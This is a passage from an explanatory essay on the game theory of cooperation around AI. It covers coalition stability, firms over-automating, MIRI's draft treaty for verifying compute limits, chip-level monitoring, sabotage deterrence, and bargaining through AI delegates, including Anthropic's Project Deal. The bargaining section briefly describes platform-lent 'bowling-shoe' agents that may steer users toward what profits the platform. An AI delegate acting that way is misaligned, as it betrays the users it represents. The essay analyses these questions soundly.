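If a member leaves a coalition of exactly this size, the rest are too few to make contributing worthwhile, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. If the coalition is any larger, the others keep contributing after one member leaves. The leaver saves *c* and loses only *m*, so members keep leaving until the coalition shrinks to the smallest size at which members contribute. The formula for this size doesn't include the total number of actors.

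With *c* at 1 and *m* at 0.3, *c*/*m* is 3.33, so four actors sign. Each signatory gets 4 × 0.3 − 1, or 0.2, and each outsider gets 1.2. With ten actors, the payoffs total 8, compared with 20 if everyone contributed. With a hundred actors, still only four sign, and the payoffs total 116 out of a possible 2,900.

Suppose the contribution is safety research anyone can use, and AI doubles its value, so *m* rises to 0.6. Two signatories are then enough, so the coalition shrinks by half.

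| Value of a contribution, *m* | Signatories out of ten | Total payoff | Total if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

All ten actors sign only in the top row, where there is hardly anything to gain. When *m* doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, they get slightly more in total, but the amount they miss out on rises from 12 to 40.

### Broad agreements that ask for little

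Real agreements can require more or less effort. Suppose each of ten actors chooses how many units of effort, *q*, to supply. Supplying *q* units lowers that actor's own payoff by *q*²/2, and each unit raises each of the ten actors' payoffs by 1. Without an agreement, each supplies one unit and gets 9.5. If all ten did what was best for the group, each would supply ten units and get 50.

| Units the agreement asks of each member | Stable membership | Resulting units per member | Average payoff of all ten |
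|---|---|---|---|
| As many as there are members | 3 | 3 | 14.3 |
| Half as many | 6 | 3 | 19.1 |
| A quarter as many | 10 | 2.5 | 21.9 |

The top row shows the agreement the signatories would choose if they cared only about their joint payoff, and only three actors would stay in it. Requiring less of each actor reduces the gain from leaving, so more actors stay, and in this example the weaker agreements do more good. But even the most demanding agreement that all ten would keep requires only about 3.5 units from each and gives them 29, well short of 50.

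Cheaper action shrinks a coalition in the linear case, but it can enlarge one under other assumptions. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) uses more general costs and benefits, and finds that large coalitions become stable only when cutting emissions becomes much cheaper. But countries could then get the same benefits by acting independently, which the paper calls the paradox of cooperation. AI that makes precautions cheaper could therefore make an agreement larger or smaller, depending on how costs and benefits change with effort, but large agreements achieve little in both models.

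### What could hold more members

These results assume that nobody punishes a member for leaving. In the linear example, ten actors could each threaten to stop contributing for good if anyone left. But if one did leave, the other nine would get 1.7 each by continuing to contribute and nothing by stopping, so the threat is hard to believe. Barrett's second model repeats the game forever but excludes threats that the members would later agree to drop, so repetition doesn't make large treaties self-enforcing.

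The examples also assume identical actors. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) instead model two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them. They find that these differences don't enlarge the coalition, and that when stable coalitions exist, they are very small.

The assumption that contributions add up matters more for AI. If one actor that keeps racing can spoil a slowdown, a member that leaves has nothing to free ride on, so an agreement among everyone can be stable, as in the stag hunt. But a coalition of four out of ten would then achieve nothing.

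Treaties can also change the payoffs by penalizing outsiders. In the linear example with *m* at 0.3, a member of a large coalition gains 0.7 by leaving, so a penalty of more than 0.7 would keep all ten in. With *m* at 0.6, a penalty above 0.4 would be enough. With penalties available, a broad agreement is therefore easier to sustain when contributions are more valuable.

Trade penalties work only if enough countries impose them. If each signatory can lower an outsider's payoff by 0.1 by refusing to trade with it, four signatories can lower it by only 0.4, and no outsider joins. Eight could lower it by 0.8, and the last two would sign. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that stops trading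 usually hurts itself too. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

Benefits reserved for members work much like penalties on outsiders. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* finds that when members receive such benefits, any coalition that nobody wants to leave will grow to include every country.

Signatories can also pay others to join. With *m* at 0.3, a fifth member needs 0.7 to make joining worthwhile, and its contribution is worth a total of 1.2 to the original four. The four could recruit all six outsiders this way and end up with 0.95 each instead of 0.2. But each recruit would end up with 2.7, so every original member would rather have been a recruit, and the payments work only if the original four can't leave.

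A minimum-participation clause prevents a treaty from taking effect until a set number of countries have ratified it. If the clause requires all ten, each actor gets 2 if all sign and nothing if any refuses. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) finds that many different agreements can enter into force under such rules, including one among all countries. But if nine have signed and one holds out, the nine could get 1.7 each by waiving the clause. The holdout would then get 2.7, so it has reason to wait and see whether they will waive it.

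### Firms that automate their customers away

Firms can damage one another through their own use of AI even when the technology works as intended. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms that each choose what share of their work to automate. Each automated task saves the firm *s* in wages. But displaced workers spend less, which costs the sector *ℓ* in sales. With *N* identical firms, the one that automated bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. Successive tasks are harder to automate, at a rate *k*, so each firm stops when it has automated a share of

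(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

The firms' combined earnings would be highest if each automated only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In the paper's example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's goods, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income. With the wage and *k* both set to 1, *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit that automation adds, per task in the firm |
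|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A single firm bears the whole loss of demand and automates the share that is best for it. Seven firms automate nearly twice as much and lose about three quarters of the profit that automation could have added. The workers lose too, so nobody in the sector benefits from the extra layoffs.

If all tasks are equally easy to automate, the firms can be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two firms, and each can save 30 by automating, but doing so causes 40 in lost sales, which the two share equally. A firm that automates then gains 10, whatever its rival does, and the rival loses 20. So both automate, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had.

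A coalition of *M* of the *N* firms takes account of *M*/*N* of the lost demand, so its members automate less as it grows. By Barrett's test of stability, a stable coalition in this model has at most three firms, however many firms there are in total. In the seven-firm case, those three would automate 55 per cent of their tasks and the other four would still automate 65 per cent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could keep even an agreement that passes Barrett's test. The test assumes that signatories comply, but rivals can't observe how much work a firm has automated, and each firm does better by automating more than agreed, whatever the others do. Automation is also hard to reverse, so later punishment can't undo a violation. With many firms, no single violation matters enough to be worth a negotiation.

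The paper recommends a tax on each automated task equal to the part of the lost demand that falls on other firms, which is 0.30 in the seven-firm case. A government can audit payrolls and purchases, so it can monitor compliance better than the firms can monitor one another.

In this model, more capable AI widens the gap between the share of work that firms automate and the share that would be best for them together. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm has another reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. When all firms do this, none gains market share. Cheaper AI doesn't widen the gap when firms already automate part of their work, because it raises both shares equally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that greater output lowers prices, so consumers may still gain overall.

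The result reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Automation then adds to demand, but each firm captures only part of the gain, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The model shows how a trap could arise, but its numbers are illustrative and don't measure the extent of the trap in any real industry.

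### What inspectors could check

Signatories to a limit on AI development would need to know more about one another's actions than these firms do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty centred on verification. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt such development, possibly for decades.

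Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban training another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

Chips are the most practical thing to count, because they are expensive and only a few companies make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through mandatory reports, power consumption and intelligence work. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A hidden 16-chip cluster running at full speed could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level.

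Data centres are harder to hide than chips, since satellites can detect their buildings and heat. Under the draft, the government of a country with a suspicious site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would first need the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services.

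Inside a data centre, inspectors would need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training a model currently requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables can effectively restrict a cluster to running models. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site at first, because chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Checking whether a permitted model is doing forbidden research is much harder. Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less in August 2025, when models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing the field much, but they expected the check to become harder as models improved.

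The draft also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes a hidden 16-chip cluster two years with today's methods would take eight months with next year's methods and under three months with the following year's.

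Verifying a research ban would mean interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to track many of them. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed.

#### Chips that report on themselves

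Inspectors could do less in person if the chips produced the evidence. *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor, attached to each AI chip, that would let others verify claims about what the chip has done or will do. Rival states would have to trust the processor's design, so they might develop it together or give each chip two processors, one from each side.

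States would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a government slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 100, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching preparations for a large secret training run than the theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

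The processors could just report violations, or they could block forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make the more stable agreement, even though blocking would prevent a state from suddenly abandoning the rules. If one state secretly found a way around the block, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating state could build up a long lead. When chips only report, the rival can drop its own restraint as soon as it sees the violation. The drawback of reporting alone is that it leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready for a very fast race.

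### How large a head start an agreement can survive

The detection lag worked out earlier limits how long a cheat can go unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie's stability model looks at what the cheat gains from that time, measured as its chance of winning the race that follows. Two states have an agreement worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*. If it doesn't, the state that defected first wins with probability *W*. Neither gains by cheating as long as

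*U*(1 − *D*)*W* < 1

| Value of winning, *U* | Risk of catastrophe, *D* | Highest *W* at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie use the top row as their main example, and think that fast detection could plausibly keep a cheat's chance of winning below 74 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on *U* being 1.5. They say that states which value territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a *U* between 2 and 10. At 5, both states would prefer to race even with equal chances of winning, unless the risk of catastrophe were above 60 per cent.

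One of the paper's conclusions, that cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning if *D* is greater than 1/*U*, is too strong. The inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. Suppose winning is worth 4 (*U*) and the risk of catastrophe (*D*) is 30 per cent, which is more than 1/*U*. A cheat with a 90 per cent chance of winning can expect 2.5 from the race and 1 from the agreement. *D* would have to exceed 75 per cent to deter cheating however likely the cheat was to win.

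In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is probably unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in their main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

The more states an agreement includes, the smaller the head start from cheating must be for the agreement to hold. Suppose equal states share the benefits of cooperation evenly, and the winner of a race takes everything, so that *U* equals the number of states. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, two states can keep an agreement if being the first to cheat raises a state's chance of winning by at most 5.6 percentage points. With five states, the limit is 2.2 points. A larger group would therefore need faster or more reliable verification, and it would have more places to inspect.

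In this model, too, a state that is far enough ahead has no reason to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other numbers are the same as in the main example, racing is worth 1.08 to it and joining is worth 1. The state that is behind could still persuade it to join by offering concessions worth slightly more than 0.08. If both states thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent instead of 10, the leader would join without concessions.

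### Outsiders, sanctions and sabotage

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years.

The draft therefore gives countries strong incentives to join. Only members could own AI chips above the limit or the equipment to make them, and outsiders could face sanctions. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. In terms of Barrett's result, losing access to chips is a penalty on outsiders. It will be large only while a few countries control the supply, because a state able to make its own chips would have much less to lose by staying out.

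If a state still goes ahead, the draft permits "Protective Actions" against it as a last resort, from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A single member may act on evidence it considers credible, and the other members promise not to retaliate against it. The Executive Council reviews the action for compliance.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage should make states hesitate to seek world domination through AI, even without a treaty. If a state tried, they argue, its rivals would disable the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

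The idea does not require persuading many countries to sign, because one capable state can carry out the threat. But a state that does so risks retaliation while all the others enjoy the safety, so each would prefer that another act. A state might also attack a harmless project by mistake, and this risk grows with the number of states able to attack, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Sabotage may also fail to deter if all it does is stop the project. In the hardware model with *U* at 2, *D* at 10 per cent and *W* at 75 per cent, cheating is worth 1.35. If a state whose project is sabotaged returns to the agreement and gets 1, it loses nothing by trying. If sabotage leaves it with only 0.5, a success rate above about 41 per cent deters it. The threat therefore has to include some lasting loss, which makes it more provocative.

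MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) objects to any reliance on deterrence. It argues that some powerful actors may want to win so badly that no threat will stop them, and that others will at least fear that such actors exist. Countries that want to survive would therefore have to make building superintelligence impossible. MIRI compares this effort to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These examples show that enemies can cooperate against a common threat, but they include only alliances that formed. MIRI accepts that countries may not see the threat from AI as clearly as they saw an invading army.

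Most of the historical cases of sabotage that Scher and colleagues give come from nuclear policy. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States also led air strikes on Iraq in 1998 after Iraq failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the United States and China would attack each other's data centres. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

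That treaty has 191 parties and most people credit it with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though a few countries acquired them outside it. Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty could not survive even one such failure. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign their draft, and suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more widely chips will spread and the harder verification will become.

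## Bargaining through AI delegates

In the treaty models, an actor either signs a fixed agreement or stays out. Real parties also negotiate over terms, and many deals fail because the transaction costs (those of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing the result) exceed what the deal is worth. An AI delegate, meaning an AI agent that negotiates or decides on behalf of a person, firm or state, could greatly reduce the costs of finding partners and negotiating. That would help where cost is the only obstacle, but less where people have a reason to hide what a deal is worth to them.

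### Coase's argument

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours would reach an efficient deal without a regulator. Suppose a factory would gain $5 million by raising its emissions, which would do $3 million of harm to nearby residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory can pay them between $3 million and $5 million for permission, and both sides gain. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to offer it more than $5 million to hold back, which is more than the harm to them, so emissions rise in this case too. The right affects only whether the factory has to pay the residents.

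In practice, bargaining has costs. With 10,000 residents, the deal creates a surplus of $2 million. If negotiating costs each resident $250 in legal fees and lost time, the total is $2.5 million, which is more than the surplus, so there is no deal. If it costs each resident $1, the total is $10,000.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI delegates could bring the cost down that far. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his version of the factory case, each of the 10,000 residents has a delegate that has learned from many conversations what its owner cares about. A parent whose child has asthma, for example, may want far more compensation than a neighbour does. When the factory proposes to raise its emissions, the delegates form a coalition almost instantly and announce a single price. The factory can then pay it or drop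 the plan. Krier suggests using automated escrow to hold the money until both sides have done their part.

Krier says that the delegates would solve the residents' collective action problem instantly. They would solve the cost of organising, the part of the problem that Olson thought grew with the size of the group. But free riding could remain. Suppose the harm is $7 million and the factory has the right to pollute. The residents would have to raise more than $5 million to keep the air clean, and each of them would have a reason to tell their delegate to offer nothing.

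#### Holdouts

A resident could also demand an absurd sum, knowing that the deal needs everyone's consent. Krier discusses this problem in a similar case, where a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. He proposes that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure might make the deal fail and everyone gets the same clearing price anyway.

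If everyone must consent and everyone gets the same price, the price has to satisfy whoever wants the most. In the factory case, one resident who wants $5,000 would raise the total from $3 million to $50 million. The club could instead pay each resident the sum they entered, but that gives residents a reason to inflate their figures, because adding $100 to one claim raises the total by only about 0.003 per cent and is very unlikely to prevent the deal.

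A price fixed in advance would remove residents' reason to exaggerate how much they want. But if each resident has even a 0.1 per cent chance of wanting more than that price, the chance that all 10,000 accept is about one in 22,000.

Krier also proposes that people who habitually demand too much lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they claim. Under the tax, a homeowner who says that blocking a project is worth $10 million would be taxed on that amount. How well the tax works depends on its rate. At 2 per cent a year, claiming an extra $100 costs $2 and brings in $100 if a deal goes through. Exaggerating is therefore still profitable if the chance of a deal that year is above 2 per cent and exaggerating hardly affects that chance. If a deal is less likely than that, people do better by claiming too little, but they risk having to accept a payment that doesn't cover the harm to them.

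The other safeguard makes any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who would have gained from it. In the factory case, residents who blocked the deal might owe up to $2 million. That should deter holdouts, but someone has to calculate the loss and collect the money. Making residents pay for refusing also takes away part of their right to refuse.

Krier expects the state to keep defining rights and enforcing contracts even when AI delegates do the bargaining. He accepts that the starting rights affect who ends up richer, that a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, and that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. Some problems would remain even with free bargaining, such as the over-automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, where each firm does better by breaking any deal to limit it.

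### When everyone has a delegate

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, but they are less sure that everyone will be better off. Running an agent takes only computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. In their example, an agent starts bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

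Agents could also make new kinds of market practical. Some methods of matching workers with jobs give better results than today's platforms but require everyone to rank a huge number of options. An agent could do the ranking after reading a description of what its owner wants. Agents could ask awkward questions too. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will conclude, but the question would reveal nothing about the applicant if every applicant's agent had committed beforehand to ask all the questions the law permits.

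But the same low costs can cause congestion, because senders share the reader's attention and each has a reason to overuse it. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Suppose an extra application costs the applicant 10 cents, is worth $1 to that applicant on average, and costs the employer $2 to read. Each applicant gains an average of 90 cents by sending it, but the total cost is $2.10, which is more than the application is worth.

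Most of the remedies that Shahidi and colleagues describe reintroduce a cost. Social media sites might charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site made the related point that some transaction costs are useful because people's willingness to bear them shows how much they want something.

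AI delegates may also serve someone other than their users. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to users. These are often better integrated with the site but may steer users towards whatever profits the platform. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, warns that platforms could also restrict how outside agents communicate. Switching platforms would then remain difficult, and the platforms would keep much of the gain from easier bargaining.

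High transaction costs already matter in copyright. AI companies train models on millions of works, and Donald Trump said in 2025 that paying for every one of them was "not doable". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026. The deals it describes mostly involve large publishers and music companies. The paper proposes that individual creators use AI agents to negotiate access, credit and payment. This seems a good use for delegates, since a licence might be worth only a few dollars, less than any lawyer would charge to negotiate it.

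### What two bargainers hide from each other

Even if bargaining is free and both delegates are loyal, some worthwhile deals will fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller and a potential buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller half the time, and in those cases the average difference is 1/3. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain over all cases would therefore be 1/6.

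In another version, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each side has a reason to exaggerate. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.517 | 0.55 | Trade at 0.533 |
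| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.517 | 0.483 | No trade, though both could gain |

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure yields a higher average gain, however many messages the two sides exchange. They only need to check incentive-compatible rules, under which both sides report their values to a neutral broker and honesty is each side's best choice, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcomes as one of these rules.

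A keen buyer can always pose as a reluctant one, so the buyer needs a reason to be honest. Under a rule that makes every worthwhile trade, the buyer and the seller must each expect to gain at least 1/6 on average to stay honest. Those gains add up to at least 1/3, but trading produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible gain. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain. A price fixed in advance at 0.5 captures 75 per cent of the possible gain without bargaining, so even perfect negotiators could add only about nine percentage points in this example.

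The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere in its own range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that either side can walk away and that no outsider subsidizes the deal. If the seller's value were always below 0.5 and the buyer's always above it, a price of 0.5 would work every time. The loss arises because neither side can be sure that a deal is worth making. Two AI developers who both know that pacing together beats racing together are in a better position, provided some division of the costs would suit both whatever their private values.

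Hard bargaining can prevent a deal even when everyone knows it is worthwhile. In an example from Manea and Maskin (2022), a buyer values an object at either 3 or 5, with equal chances, and it is worth nothing to the seller. The seller earns 3 by charging 3 and an average of 2.5 by charging 5, so it charges 3 and always sells. The total gain averages 4. If the higher value rises from 5 to 7, the seller earns an average of 3.5 by charging 7, so it charges 7 and loses the sale when the buyer's value is 3. The total gain then falls to an average of 3.5. If AI makes an agreement much more valuable to some parties than to others, one party could similarly hold out for a larger share and leave the parties with less in total.

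### The same problem in a large group

With more people, the loss can become almost complete. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent. Each person privately knows what they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows.

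In a large group, what one person says a project is worth to them hardly affects whether it goes ahead. Someone who values it highly can therefore claim not to, pay less, and probably still get the benefit. A scheme that removes this incentive to lie can't charge such people much more than it charges those who care least, so it doesn't raise enough to cover the cost.

Suppose a group could set up a shared monitoring system that costs 0.4 per member. Its value to each member is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The last column shows the highest chance any scheme could have of providing the system if members may refuse to take part and no outside money is available.

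| Members | Chance that the system is worth its cost | Highest chance of providing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 5 | 78% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.2% |

As the group grows, the system becomes more likely to be worth having but less likely to exist. Free communication doesn't change the last column, which is already calculated on that assumption.

The numbers depend on the cost rising with the size of the group. If the system cost a fixed total of 4, ten members could again provide it at most 3 per cent of the time, but a thousand could provide it about 88 per cent of the time, because each would need to pay very little. In the factory case the cost rises as it does in the table, because every extra resident is another person who suffers from the pollution. A safety tool that anyone can copy for free is closer to the fixed-cost case.

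A group can escape the result in other ways. If members' values are closely related, each person's report is evidence about the others' values, and a scheme can compare reports to discourage lying. If the group can exclude people who don't pay, pretending not to care becomes less attractive. A government can also tax everyone, which removes the right to refuse. Krier's rule that vetoers must reimburse others weakens that right.

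### Delegates that can prove what a deal is worth

Both theorems assume that people know things about themselves that others can't check. If a delegate could prove how much its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) values a deal, that assumption would no longer hold, and the two sides could trade whenever it was worthwhile.

People might volunteer proof of how much they value a deal. Suppose a buyer values an object at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the seller asks a higher price of buyers who seem to value it more. A buyer at 0.2 gains by proving it. The seller will then assume that a buyer who offers no proof values the object at 0.6 on average, so a buyer at 0.4 also gains by offering proof. The same reasoning leads a buyer at 0.6 to offer proof, and the seller can then infer that a buyer who stays silent is at 0.8.

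A delegate can prove only what it has evidence for. A company's accounts can show what a three-month delay would cost it in sales, but no record shows how much its leaders care about being first to build a new technology. The delegate has to rely on what its principal says about values like that, and a principal who would have lied to the other side can lie to the delegate instead.

Even honest principals may not be able to say what they want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, including the commute, the schools and the style of the building. They expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple. Krier suggests protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A proof can show that a figure matches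 a record, but not that the record is true.

Proving how much it values a deal can also hurt a side, because a seller who knows the most a buyer would pay can charge almost that much. Both sides may therefore prefer a mediator that sees the two values, sets a price between them and reveals neither. The theorems might not apply to delegates when reliable records show each side's value and both sides trust the mediator. Those conditions are more plausible for a pollution claim backed by medical bills than for a government's view of military advantage.

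### An economy of bartering agents

Bargaining faces obstacles besides private information. In an experiment they described in a blog post, Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents with no reason to lie could trade with one another without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. It took one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

Barter is hard because two traders rarely each want what the other has. If wants are random, the chance that the agent holding the good you want also wants yours is one in three in a group of four, and one in eleven in a group of twelve. Traders without a direct match have to arrange a chain of swaps.

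Barter worked with very few agents, but the success rate dropped below 50 per cent by 8 to 12 agents. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also helped less than Imas and Krishnan had hoped, and the IOUs never became a currency, even though the agents said in conversation that money would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan gave the agents an exchange where they could bid for goods with money, every agent succeeded, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

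The experiment is small and informal, and its trading setting is about as simple as possible. The perfect score also assumes an exchange that never fails. In a run with eight agents, prices didn't move, so the agents didn't have to discover them. More capable models might do better at barter. Still, the result counts against the idea that agents will work out their own institutions just because they can communicate easily. Imas and Krishnan conclude that people will have to design those institutions, including ways to establish identity, make payments and track reputations.

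A currency also wouldn't solve the residents' problem with the factory, since money doesn't stop free riding.

### When one side has the better delegate

Krier compares delegates to phones, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He suggests that governments or charities pay for basic delegates for people who can't afford them. Shahidi and colleagues are less certain that delegates will be equal. They note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal.

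The most direct evidence on bargaining through AI delegates comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. An AI first interviewed each person about what to sell and what to buy. The agents then negotiated without human help. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals people actually carried out.

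Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

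Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. What mattered was the model.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, they rated their deals 4.06 and the others rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

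The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues. Both models came from Anthropic, which sells them and so has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth paying for. The test is reasonable evidence that a better model can win better terms, but it provides little evidence of how large the advantage would be between companies or governments.

Unequal delegates can shift the price in one side's favor without preventing a deal, but they give both sides a reason to spend more on their delegates. By Anthropic's estimates, if both seller and buyer moved from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Suppose the upgrade costs $1 per deal and leads to no extra deals. The two sides are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by upgrading whether or not the other does, but if both upgrade, the seller ends up 77 cents worse off and the buyer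 $1.23 worse off than if neither had.

The inequality may be more damaging among rivals. A company or state that expects the other side's delegate to outwit it could refuse to negotiate through delegates at all. Its worry would be reasonable, given the finding that people don't notice a bad deal.

### Tools for agreement and for conspiracy

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched six tools that near-term AI might make possible. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to build.

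| Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group, summarise where they agree and propose next steps |
| Automated negotiation | Let delegates bargain through a neutral system that both sides trust with confidential information |
| Arbitrarily easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly and cheaply through a neutral AI adjudicator |
| Background networking | Search continually for people who would gain by working together |
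| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's internal records with its public claims |
| Confidential monitoring | Let an AI auditor check one party's records for another, then delete the data |

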